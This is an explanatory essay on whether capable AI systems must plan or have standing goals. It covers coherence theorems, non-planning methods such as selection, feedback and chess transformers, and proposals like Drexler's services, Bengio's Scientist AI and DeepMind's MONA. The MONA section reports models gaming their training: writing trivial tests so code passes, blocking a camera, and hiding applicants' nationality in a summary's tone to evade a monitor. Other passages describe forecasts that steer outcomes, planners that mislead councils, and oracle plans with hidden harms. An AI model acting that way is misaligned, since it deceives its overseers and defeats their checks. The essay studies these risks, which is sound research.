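In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley questioned an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley found that none of these theorems proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that someone can exploit an agent whose degrees of belief violate the rules of probability, but they don't constrain the agent's preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are complete and transitive.

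Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose an agent prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still prefers neither after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. The gap remains even if the agent has to choose one, because it can choose arbitrarily.

Such an agent can avoid being exploited if it never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. It could swap them for the album, which it doesn't prefer but doesn't mind taking, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Its preferences allow both trades but don't require either. If it follows the rule, then once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

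Thornley proves that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, even if those preferences have gaps, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. The rule would also stop the pizza buyer, whose preferences are circular, from trading in circles, but only by making them act against one of those preferences. After swapping mushroom for pineapple, they would have to refuse onion, which they prefer to pineapple, because they prefer mushroom to onion.

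One critic objected that real agents don't know all their future options. An agent might keep a violin, turning down first the egg with a dollar and then the album with a dollar. If the violin then breaks and only the egg or the album is available, without the dollar, the rule forbids choosing either. Thornley answers that in cases like this, the loss may be due to the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences. An agent with complete preferences that liked the violin best would have been just as unlucky. Still, the example shows that an agent can't always follow the rule in an unpredictable world.

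Thornley's argument shows that a system can avoid sure losses without having complete preferences, but the way developers train it might still force it to have them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data for AI training generally have to pick one of two options and can't say that they are incomparable. It argues that this makes current alignment methods flawed from the start.

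Tests of AI systems can hide gaps in the same way. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which elicits preferences from language models and computes utilities from them, defines preferences as coherent if they are complete and transitive. If a model must choose between the egg and the album, a gap can look like indifference or a slight preference. Adding a dollar to one side and asking again would help distinguish the three.

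### How strong is the pressure to be consistent?

Grace argues against Shah that even if the theorems don't rule out any behaviour, inconsistency might be harmful enough to make some behaviour more likely. She imagines an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. An outsider could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal, but if the bot really wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, then both the bot and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses.

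Grace's argument depends on what is happening inside the system. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second is more likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, she expects a system that resolves its internal conflicts to become a less wasteful version of itself, and so usually more goal-directed, rather than a system whose only preference is to twitch.

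A commenter replied that it is hard to define preferences without referring to behaviour, so Shah's objection also applies to any attempt to say what the bot "really" wants. Grace admits that it isn't obvious what counts as a preference inside a system, and that her argument may not apply to systems that have nothing like preferences. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, as the Allais paradox shows.

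Adam Bales, who co-wrote the review that lists coherence arguments, found no money pump for continuity in a more detailed 2023 article. The closest thing is an agent so afraid of some outcome that it would pay a penny to avoid any risk of it, however small. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a little safety for each penny, so it isn't a sure loss.

Bales also doubts that competition eliminates every exploitable agent. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board. Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so its preferences form a cycle, like the pizza buyer's. Yet companies run by majority vote survive in competitive markets. To exploit such preferences, someone has to know about them and be able to offer the right trades. Fraudsters usually find it easier to lie, which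 can also work on agents with consistent preferences.

Making a system consistent also takes effort that developers could put into improving it in other ways, and calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world is computationally intractable. Bales concludes that complete immunity to exploitation is probably not worth the computation and effort, though he allows that development may move AI systems partway toward it, especially in situations they often encounter. Arbital also says that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But it adds that a machine much cleverer than people may still look consistent to them, because they may be unable to spot its remaining inconsistencies.

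### Training that rewards outcomes

Yudkowsky responded to Shah's objection again in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He argued that the objection does not account for how developers produce AI systems, because almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will penalise a strategy that runs in circles. Such training would eliminate a system that placed enormous value on a particular history of circular trades, even though such a system is logically possible.

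Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for each delivery, minus 0.01 for each step. If it delivers a parcel in ten steps, it earns 0.90. If it first makes a three-step loop, it earns 0.87. With enough practice, training will favour the direct route. This prediction requires no theorem about the robot's preferences, and it holds even though some strange utility function would make the loop ideal.

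This argument is better than one based on the theorems alone, but it depends on what developers reward. In the discussion that followed, one participant divided the case for danger into two claims, that a system will care about outcomes and that a very competent system that cares about outcomes will seek things like power and resources. Shah's point was that the first claim needs its own argument. The participant agreed that training on outcomes is a good reason to believe the first claim, and expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but knew of no conclusive proof.

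The 2025 essay *Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard* also attributes to Yudkowsky the belief that superintelligent AI will by default be a pure consequentialist, meaning that it cares only about what happens in the future, and traces his claim about utility maximisers to that belief. A commenter doubted that he had ever made so strong a claim. Whether a system cares only about outcomes matters because developers can grade conduct as well as results. If they mark down an AI sales assistant for lying even when the customer buys, training favours a system that treats honesty as more than a means to a sale.

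One person in the 2026 discussion also imagined a school class running a stock market in which all the students trade to push prices to their favourite numbers, such as 666, and none cares about making money. The example was meant to show that obvious opportunities for profit could persist. Another person replied that these students would soon run out of money, and that any who happened to trade more consistently would come to dominate the market. That would probably happen if nobody intervened, but a teacher could keep topping up the students' accounts, just as a developer can keep running a system that others can easily exploit.

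### Consistent choices without planning

The theorems describe how choices must fit together if they satisfy certain axioms, but they don't specify the mechanism that makes the choices. Choosing consistently is neither sufficient nor necessary for planning. The parcel robot with three fixed instructions never undoes its own work, and someone could describe it as maximising the chance of getting the parcel, although it predicts nothing. A program that used a different scoring rule for each decision could compare predicted outcomes every time and still keep undoing its own work.

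Consistency has more to do with steering toward an outcome, because a system that keeps undoing its own progress will rarely reach a difficult one. Grace compares such a system to two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other, so they don't get as far in any direction as either would alone.

Consistency doesn't require a standing goal either. Suppose an office robot moves a desk to the window whenever Ann asks, and back to the wall whenever Ben asks. It may spend all day carrying the desk back and forth, using electricity on every trip. If it preferred the desk in one place, this would look like a money pump. But if it is built only to carry out the latest request, it loses nothing it prefers to keep, and it leaves the desk alone when nobody asks.

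## What could achieve long-horizon outcomes without planning?

According to the search argument, anything that reliably reaches difficult and distant outcomes must have a way to find the rare sequences of actions that work. But that search could be trial and error, or somebody could have finished it years before the system acts. Proposed alternatives to planning include natural selection, feedback, stored answers, learning from reward, imitation of a planner and the combined work of many participants. Their apparent foresight comes from different sources, and the source largely determines how each copes with new situations.

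### Natural selection

Natural selection has produced wings and eyes without predicting anything. Organisms vary, pass on some of their differences and leave different numbers of descendants. A mutation spreads if it helps its carriers reproduce in their current conditions. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, Jacob (1977) rejected the comparison between natural selection and an engineer, partly because an engineer works from a plan of the finished product.

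Selection's lack of foresight matters most when an advantage takes two steps. An engineer would make the first change for the sake of the second, but selection does nothing to preserve the first unless it already helps. Suppose the advantage requires two mutations, each of which occurs once in a million births. If the first helps by itself, its carriers multiply, and the second turns up after roughly another million births. If the first is useless alone, both have to occur in the same birth, unless the first lingers by luck, and that happens about once in a trillion births.

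Evolution can take a long time to reach even a large and permanent reward. In an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski started, twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* live in flasks that contain plenty of citrate, a food they originally couldn't use. After 15 years, cells in one population evolved the ability to use it, and their descendants then took over that flask. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the other eleven populations still hadn't evolved this ability after 30 years.

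Selection can produce something that resembles foresight. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) made lineages of bacteria switch back and forth between two forms, and each switch required a new mutation. Lineages that failed to switch went extinct, according to ESPCI Paris - PSL's *When Evolution Learns to Evolve*. One result was a stretch of DNA that mutated unusually often, which made the next switch easier. In the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*, Rainey says that this shows how evolution can gain "what appears to be 'foresight'". The bacteria were ready for the next switch because their ancestors had survived earlier ones while slower lineages died out, not because they had forecast it. The same stretch of DNA would probably be little help with a different challenge.

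The essay *Optimisation* compares bacteria that develop resistance to an antibiotic with a hacker who finds a way into a secure system. Both get past a defence, but only the hacker predicts what will work. The essay argues that selected behaviour usually carries over poorly to new conditions, as when people's evolved appetites lead them to eat enough ice cream to damage their hearts. Selection doesn't plan, but it can produce animals that do, including rats, and they can handle some situations that their ancestors never met.

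### Feedback and reactive robots

Like a thermostat, Rodney Brooks's mobile robots reacted to what they sensed at the moment. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes a control system divided into parts that run in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action. One part might turn the robot away from obstacles while another makes it wander. The robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. A historical review with the same main title quotes Brooks's later clarification that he rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine but allowed partial models of the world.

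Philip Agre and David Chapman applied a related idea to the arcade game Pengo. Spector explains in *Situated Activity* that the player moves a penguin around a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks, which slide and kill whatever they hit. A player who kicks a block at a bee seems to have foreseen the collision. Agre and Chapman's program, Pengi, only had to detect that a block stood between the penguin and a bee, because its designers already knew what kicking such a block would do. In *Pengi* (1987), they described the result as "apparently planful activity" that needed no explicit model of the world.

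Chapman went further in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, writing that activity doesn't require plans and doesn't necessarily benefit from them. Pengi supports this claim for a game in which the screen shows almost everything that matters and the player can change course at any moment. Agents can also arrange their surroundings so that simple reactions are enough. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill studied how the conventions agents maintain as they work reduce the computation a task requires. A cook who always hangs the knife on the same hook, for instance, never has to work out where it is, though the routine fails if a visitor leaves the knife in a drawer.

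Feedback can fail when reaching a goal requires first moving away from it. A robot that always rolls toward a lamp will get stuck in a dead end that points at the lamp. Its designer can add a rule for following walls, but only after thinking of dead ends or watching the robot get stuck in one.

Simple feedback also corrects an error only after it occurs. It does little harm if a house gets a little cold before the heater comes on, but a dam operator who opens the gates only when water pours over the top has waited too long. The operator could open them at a lower water level, but someone would have to choose that level by predicting how fast the reservoir fills or by learning from earlier floods.

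### Stored responses

A system that has already stored the right response doesn't have to work one out. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour, whatever the other person typed. Its programmers would write a reply to every possible opening remark, then to every remark the person could make next, and so on until the hour was up. The machine would only have to find the branch that matched the conversation so far and print the next line. It could set up a joke in the second minute and deliver the punchline in the fiftieth without planning, because its programmers had written both in advance.

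Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He compared it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, reveals that it lacks intelligence. The dispute is about what counts as intelligence, and on either view the machine doesn't predict anything when it prints a line.

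This would take an enormous amount of programming, as did the robot with ten billion instructions. If the other person had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the programmers would have to write 10^60 replies for the last turn alone. They would also have to foresee everything that could come up. Block considered the objection that the machine couldn't discuss recent events. He answered that the programmers could simulate someone who, like Robinson Crusoe, had heard no news for 25 years, or could update the machine from time to time.

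In conversation, a machine can sensibly say that it doesn't know, but that answer doesn't help if it has to put out an unfamiliar kind of fire. Block argued that programmers could in principle extend the method to a robot, since only a finite number of distinguishable sensory inputs can reach it in a given time. The robot would be ready for every situation only because its programmers had prepared it for each one.

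### Learning from reward

Model-free reinforcement learning needs neither a teacher nor a world model. The learner keeps a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it after acting. One simple rule is

new value = *v* + α(*r* + *v*′ − *v*)

As in the rule for Lind's simulated raven, *v* is the action's old value and α is the speed of learning. The term *r* is the immediate reward, and *v*′ is the value of the best action available next.

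Suppose the parcel robot learns this way, with α = 0.5. It gets a reward of 1 for picking up the parcel and nothing for taking the key or opening the door. Instead of taking the key, it can go to a charging point, which ends the attempt and has a value of 0.2. All other values start at 0. While trying actions at random, the robot takes the key, opens the door and picks up the parcel on four attempts. Its values change as follows.

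| After attempt | Take the key | Open the door | Pick up the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

On the first attempt, only picking up the parcel gains value. On the second, opening the door gains value because it leads to an action that now has some. By the third, taking the key has gained some value too. After the fourth, taking the key has a higher value than charging, so a robot that chooses the action with the highest value will give up the immediate reward and take the key. It has no model of the door or the parcel and never predicts what taking the key will lead to. The reward two moves later influences its choice through a value learned on earlier attempts.

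That number can be out of date. Suppose the robot has practised until all three values are 1, and then someone removes the parcel for good. On the first wasted trip, only the value of picking up the parcel falls. The value of taking the key doesn't start to fall until the third trip, and it drops below 0.2 only after eight wasted trips. A planner would go straight to the charging point as soon as its model showed that the parcel was gone.

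The method also has to reach the reward by chance before it can learn from it. If a task requires 20 correct moves in a row and each move has three options, a learner that chooses at random has about one chance in 3.5 billion of completing it per attempt. Designers can help by rewarding partial progress, but they have to know what counts as progress. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes a related problem in training that adjusts the probabilities of moves directly. The learner gets information only about moves it tries, so once a move's probability reaches zero, it can never learn that the move was good.

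### Chess without search

A network can learn from an existing planner's answers instead of discovering everything by trial and error. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this could go in chess. Their network learned from Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through possible continuations as Deep Blue did, but uses a small neural network to judge positions.

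Researchers took the positions from ten million games that people had played on Lichess. The chess engine Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters. To play, it scores every legal move and chooses the one with the highest score, without working through any replies.

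In fast "blitz" games against people on Lichess, this network reached an Elo rating of 2895. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points. Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people may resign lost positions that programs would play on, that programs may punish occasional blunders more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. Memorisation can't explain the network's strength, because it solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data.

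When several moves were almost certain to win, the network gave them nearly the same score and could switch from one winning approach to another without finishing the game, which a planner would be less likely to do. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by consulting Stockfish when the five best moves all scored above 99%. So the system that received the high rating occasionally relied on a planner during games as well as in training.

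*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer network with 191 million parameters that is rated 2374, compared with 2299 for the 2024 network on the same scale. It chooses a move after evaluating the position once, using about a fifty-sixth as much computation as the 2024 network. When it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the move with the best result, its rating rose to 2466. This second method is a very short form of planning, because the program uses the rules of chess to generate the next positions and compares them.

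The newer network learned from a planner too. Its training data came from self-play by Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's networks learn to match how often the search visited each move. If the search makes 400 of its 600 visits to one move, the network learns to give that move a probability of about two thirds.

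Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the newer network without further search. It played against itself, choosing each move from a single evaluation, and learned from a one-step value update like the parcel robot's. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, give or take 8, and they warn that choosing the best of many versions may have inflated the gain. Most of the network's strength therefore came from imitating search, although 2,000 training steps are too few to tell how far learning without search could go. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster", which *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses for the same network, because nobody has tested such networks in games at slow, classical time controls.

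Search still helps, especially when the important consequences are several moves away. Before the extra training, the network found 99.9% of checkmates in one move but only 58.0% of checkmates in five. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an older Leela network was rated 2292 when it chose moves directly and 2858 when it used 400 simulations per move. With that gap, the version with search should score about 96% against the version without it.

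Imitation also works less well in unfamiliar positions. For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained another 270-million-parameter network to imitate Stockfish's best moves, using data that excluded positions with features such as a third white queen. The network chose Stockfish's top move 56.3% of the time in ordinary positions and about 30% of the time in positions with more pieces of one type than players start with. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it did so only 2.0% of the time, although 90.2% of its moves on those boards were still legal.

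Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened search-based engines. It came third of six in standard chess, fifth when the pieces started in a shuffled order, and last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Against opponents on Lichess, however, shuffling the pieces made almost no difference to its rating. They suspect this is because people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, while a search-based engine handles both versions the same way.

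All these networks play without explicit search, meaning nobody programmed them to try out sequences of moves. They may still plan internally, and Monroe and colleagues cite evidence that a Leela network had learned to look ahead.

### Markets, ant colonies and offices

A group can also reach an outcome that none of its members has in mind. Ants that find food leave a scent trail, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trail. If one route to the food takes half as long as another, an ant can make twice as many round trips on it in the same time, so the short route collects scent twice as fast. More ants then follow it and add more scent, until nearly all of them use it, even though no ant has compared the routes. But if the short route opens only after the long one has a strong trail, the colony may stay on the long one. Army ants that lose the main trail sometimes follow one another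 in a circle until they die.

Markets coordinate people in a similar way. If a disease kills many hens, eggs become more expensive, bakers use fewer of them and farmers raise more hens, although nobody is in charge of the country's egg supply. Unlike ants, many of these people plan. A farmer who buys chicks has to estimate what eggs will sell for months later, when the hens start to lay. Some market behaviour may need less planning, since traders can drop habits that lose money without understanding why, and firms that keep them can go bankrupt. *Optimisation* points out that such selection and reinforcement can produce much of what economists usually explain by incentives.

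Prices also leave out whatever nobody pays for. If factories can pollute a river for free, the market gives them no reason to stop, even if every owner would prefer a clean river. Farmers who all respond to the same high price may raise too many hens and push the price down again.

An office that follows rules can serve a distant purpose in much the same way. One clerk checks the width of the stairs in a proposed building and another counts the exits, and decades later fewer people die in fires. Neither clerk had to think about how a fire spreads, but the people who wrote the rules had to predict it or learn it from earlier fires. If a new building material burns in a way the rules don't cover, both clerks may approve a dangerous building.

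### Replacing planning or moving it

The six methods differ in how much they depend on a planner and in how they cope with new or unrepeatable tasks.

| Method | Planning earlier or elsewhere? | Copes with a situation that nothing prepared it for? | Works with only one attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | None needed | Sometimes, after many generations and deaths | No |
| Feedback and reactive robots | Usually by the designer, but none in an amoeba | Yes, if what it senses still indicates the right next step | Yes, if it can correct errors in time |
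| Stored responses | Usually by whoever wrote the responses | No | Yes, if the right response is in store |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | None needed, though designers often help | Usually only after further attempts | Only after practice on similar tasks |
| Amortised policy | Yes, during training | Partly, if the situation resembles its training | Yes, on familiar kinds of task |
| Distributed processes | None in ant trails, much in markets and offices | Sometimes, through gradual adjustment | Only if the participants or rule-makers foresaw the problem |

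One way to tell whether a method replaces planning is to ask whether it would still work if nobody had ever planned. Natural selection and ant trails would still work. So would a robot that learned entirely from its own attempts, though someone would have had to build it. These methods do replace planning, but they result in failed organisms, wasted trips and long delays.

Block's machine and the chess network of 2024 can act without planning because the planning took place earlier. The machine would have nothing sensible to print without its programmers, and the network learned from Stockfish estimates that took 24 years of engine time to compute. That earlier work is easy to overlook because the network answers almost at once. Leela's case is less obvious because the engine learns from its own games, without an outside teacher. But its search does the planning during training, and a network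 that later plays without search draws on the results.

Feedback can belong to either group, since an engineer designed the thermostat but natural selection shaped the amoeba.

Moving planning into training can still be very useful, and it weakens the claim that a capable system must plan when it acts. Almost every chess game soon reaches positions no one has played before, and a trained network handles most of them well. But Ruoss and colleagues note that this kind of supervised training is unlikely to produce a system that plays much better than its teacher. Getting better results than any existing planner requires another source of improvement, such as search or extensive trial and error.

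### When there is only one attempt

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection, in which a process can test many options, from control, in which it gets only one path. An algorithm that trains a neural network can try millions of settings and keep the last. A missile in flight can't go back and try another route. A chess program can't take back its moves either, but it can examine many possible moves before making one. Demski thinks that putting a search inside the controller like this is the best way we know to build very powerful controllers.

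Suppose a robot on a distant moon has a jammed drill, and pulling it the wrong way will snap it. No one has seen a jam exactly like this. Trial and error would probably break the drill before the robot learned how to free it. Feedback could work if the strain rose slowly enough for the robot to stop in time. A trained policy might succeed if it had freed drills from similar jams. A robot with a good model of the drill could plan: it could test a hundred pulls in the model, break the simulated drill in most of them, and then make a pull that worked.

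Planning would not guarantee success. A commenter on Demski's essay points out that a search takes place within a model, so a system with the wrong model may find a plan that works very well in the model but not in the real world. If the robot's model had the wrong value for the metal's strength, the drill could still snap.

Engineers could instead train a model-free learner on simulated drills and send the finished policy to the robot, which might then free the real drill on its first attempt without planning itself. But the simulator would have predicted the result of each practice pull, and training would have favoured the pulls with good results. This is planning by Sutton and Barto's broad definition, since it uses a model to improve a policy. Because this planning would happen before the robot acted, the engineers would need to know enough about the jam to simulate it and have time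 to retrain the policy.

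## Can a system plan without having goals of its own?

The robot with the jammed drill might plan carefully how to pull it free, but its engineers chose that goal. Several AI researchers want to build very capable systems that also plan towards goals set by people. They accept that difficult work takes planning, but deny that a planner needs goals that last beyond the request. Drexler would let people choose the plan. Yoshua Bengio would build a system that only answers questions. A team at Google DeepMind would let the system act, but train it so that it gets no extra reward for looking past its next step.

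### Plans for people to choose from

Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Services can also develop new services, so the collection could eventually do nearly anything people ask for. No service needs broad aims, and none has to rewrite itself, because the services that do AI research produce other systems.

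*The Resource Frame* adds a way to organise large projects, called a structured agency architecture. Suppose a city wants protection from floods. Generative models write several plans, perhaps for a barrier across the river, restored wetlands upstream, or new housing on higher ground. Analytical models examine the plans from different perspectives and answer the council's questions. The council picks a plan or asks for a revision. Other systems then carry out separate tasks, each with limited authority and a limited budget, while monitoring systems report the results so that people can revise the plan.

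Drexler calls such plans "information artifacts, not commitments". A model that writes one can finish in an afternoon and never deal with the river again. The aim of keeping the city dry may last for decades, but it belongs to the council. Drexler sets no limit on the systems' intelligence, and thinks smarter ones would do better in every role. He notes that human organisations already run large projects this way. He claims only that the arrangement reduces risk, because it leaves some kinds of failure unaddressed.

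Some people doubt that AI systems could help manage other AI systems, because they expect them all to join forces and rebel. Drexler replies that this assumes too much, including that every system is a goal-seeking entity. A problem closer to his own concerns is that developers select AI systems for pleasing people. If they train the planning model on which plans councils choose, and councils like barriers, the model may learn to understate what barriers cost. It could do this without any lasting goal of promoting barriers, and a council that couldn't check the figures would still choose badly.

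### Answers without actions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions but not act. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They want people to use it for scientific research and as a check on AI agents, where it would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm. They also want it to help people build still smarter systems more safely, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

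Answering questions can still change the world. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month if nobody publishes a forecast. If a trusted system publishes a forecast of 99%, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank then has a 99% chance of failing. Both forecasts would be accurate. But if the system is scored on the squared gap between its forecast and the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for survival), the expected error is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and about 0.01 for a forecast of 99%. Training the system on the results of its own published forecasts would therefore favour the 99% forecast. The system would be steering the bank toward collapse through its answers, although nobody had given it any aim except accuracy.

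Bengio and his colleagues suggest two precautions that would help here. One is to keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world. In the bank example, developers could train the system only on old records, which its forecasts can't alter. The other is to ask only counterfactual questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast. The right answer is 10%, regardless of how customers would react to a forecast of 99%.

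By itself, a Scientist AI would supply the world model for planning and leave the rest of the planning to the user. A doctor who asks it about the likely effects of twenty treatments and picks the best is the one planning. But, as with the hypothetical planner that Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed, a short program could submit the same questions and order the best treatment, and the two together would be a system that acts. The safety of the proposal therefore depends partly on what people connect to the Scientist AI.

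### Foresight from an overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method for systems that do act, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The researchers are most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one, and people may not recognise the strategy as a hack.

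Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system to choose the action with the highest expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the current step, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the next two, and γ discounts later rewards. MONA replaces this with

*r*₀ + *A*₀

where *A*₀ is an overseer's approval of the current step. The overseer estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, and must do so without observing what it leads to. The system can still learn to take a step that only pays off much later, but only if the overseer can see that the step is a good idea.

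In one of their experiments, a simulated agent on a grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the intended route takes ten steps, the agent earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The agent could instead block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole. If that takes 25 steps, it earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, so ordinary training favours this route.

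Now suppose the overseer rates each position by the reward the intended route would earn from there. After a step along that route, nine steps remain, so the approval is 0.91, and subtracting the penalty for the step gives a total of 0.90. After a step away from it, eleven remain, and the total is 0.88. The agent takes the intended route because the second box's reward never affects the value of the first step toward the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues trained agents this way, the agents did not learn to block the camera. The hack appeared more often as training took account of more future steps.

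The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA wrote better code, despite a lower measured score. Farquhar and colleagues repeated each kind of training ten times. To leave room for improvement, they had told the model to act like a bad programmer, which they think subtly affected what it learned.

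In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten version alone. Farquhar and colleagues had invented the data so that cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version. Models trained by either method almost never triggered the monitor, but the model with ordinary training scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality.

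The ordinary model had learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary cited "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary described her margin as extremely low and in need of careful consideration. Changing nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but did not affect the MONA model's. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

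A further test with the loan applications shows that preventing the hack depends heavily on the overseer not looking at results. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The hack came back, because a summary with the right tone led that copy to the right decision and so earned approval.

These experiments show that developers can remove a particular multi-step strategy by limiting what training rewards, at least in small tasks built to encourage that strategy. They don't measure whether a system has standing goals. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state and reward, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later ones too. The MONA agent can therefore still have a reason to mislead its overseer about the current step. It may also follow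 long-range strategies it picked up in some other way, for instance if its developers gave it a "character" with aims of its own.

Even when MONA works, it can keep a system from learning good actions that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move in advance, so a system trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. MONA can still do better than imitation. If approval reflects how well an expert could expect to do after each action, a system that maximises it will do at least as well as the expert. But Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, because they think people can still detect and correct most of those systems' hacks.

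### Dangerous plans without a dangerous planner

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth asks him to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to get many details right to respect them. Nobody has chosen or carried out any plan on the list, but even an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, would have to search through it.

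Suppose people would accept a working plan only if it met 30 independent conditions, each of which half of working plans meet. Only one working plan in 2^30, or about a billion, would then be acceptable, so 100 plans from the oracle would almost certainly not include one. Wentworth thinks many people imagine that about half of the 100 would be reasonable. Raemon adds that people might not be able to tell which plans are harmful, and that an oracle trained to produce reasonable-looking plans might produce plans whose harms are hidden.

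Yudkowsky had put a similar argument to Ngo in 2021. He imagined a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no thoughts or desires, but the actions could still kill anyone who carries them out. For the same reason, he saw no obvious gain in safety from having a superintelligent designer of tiny machines give its DNA sequences to a person to email to the laboratory.

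This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a system is safe because it only writes plans. It doesn't show that planning brings standing goals with it, and it holds either way. But it depends on how the oracle finds its plans. The figure of one in a billion assumes that the oracle is equally likely to pick any plan that works, and no practical planner searches like that. Most straight lines across a city run through buildings, but a route planner never suggests driving through one because its map offers only roads. There is no such map for curing cancer, and although training on plans written by people would make the oracle favour similar ones, the harder the problem, the further it may have to search beyond them.

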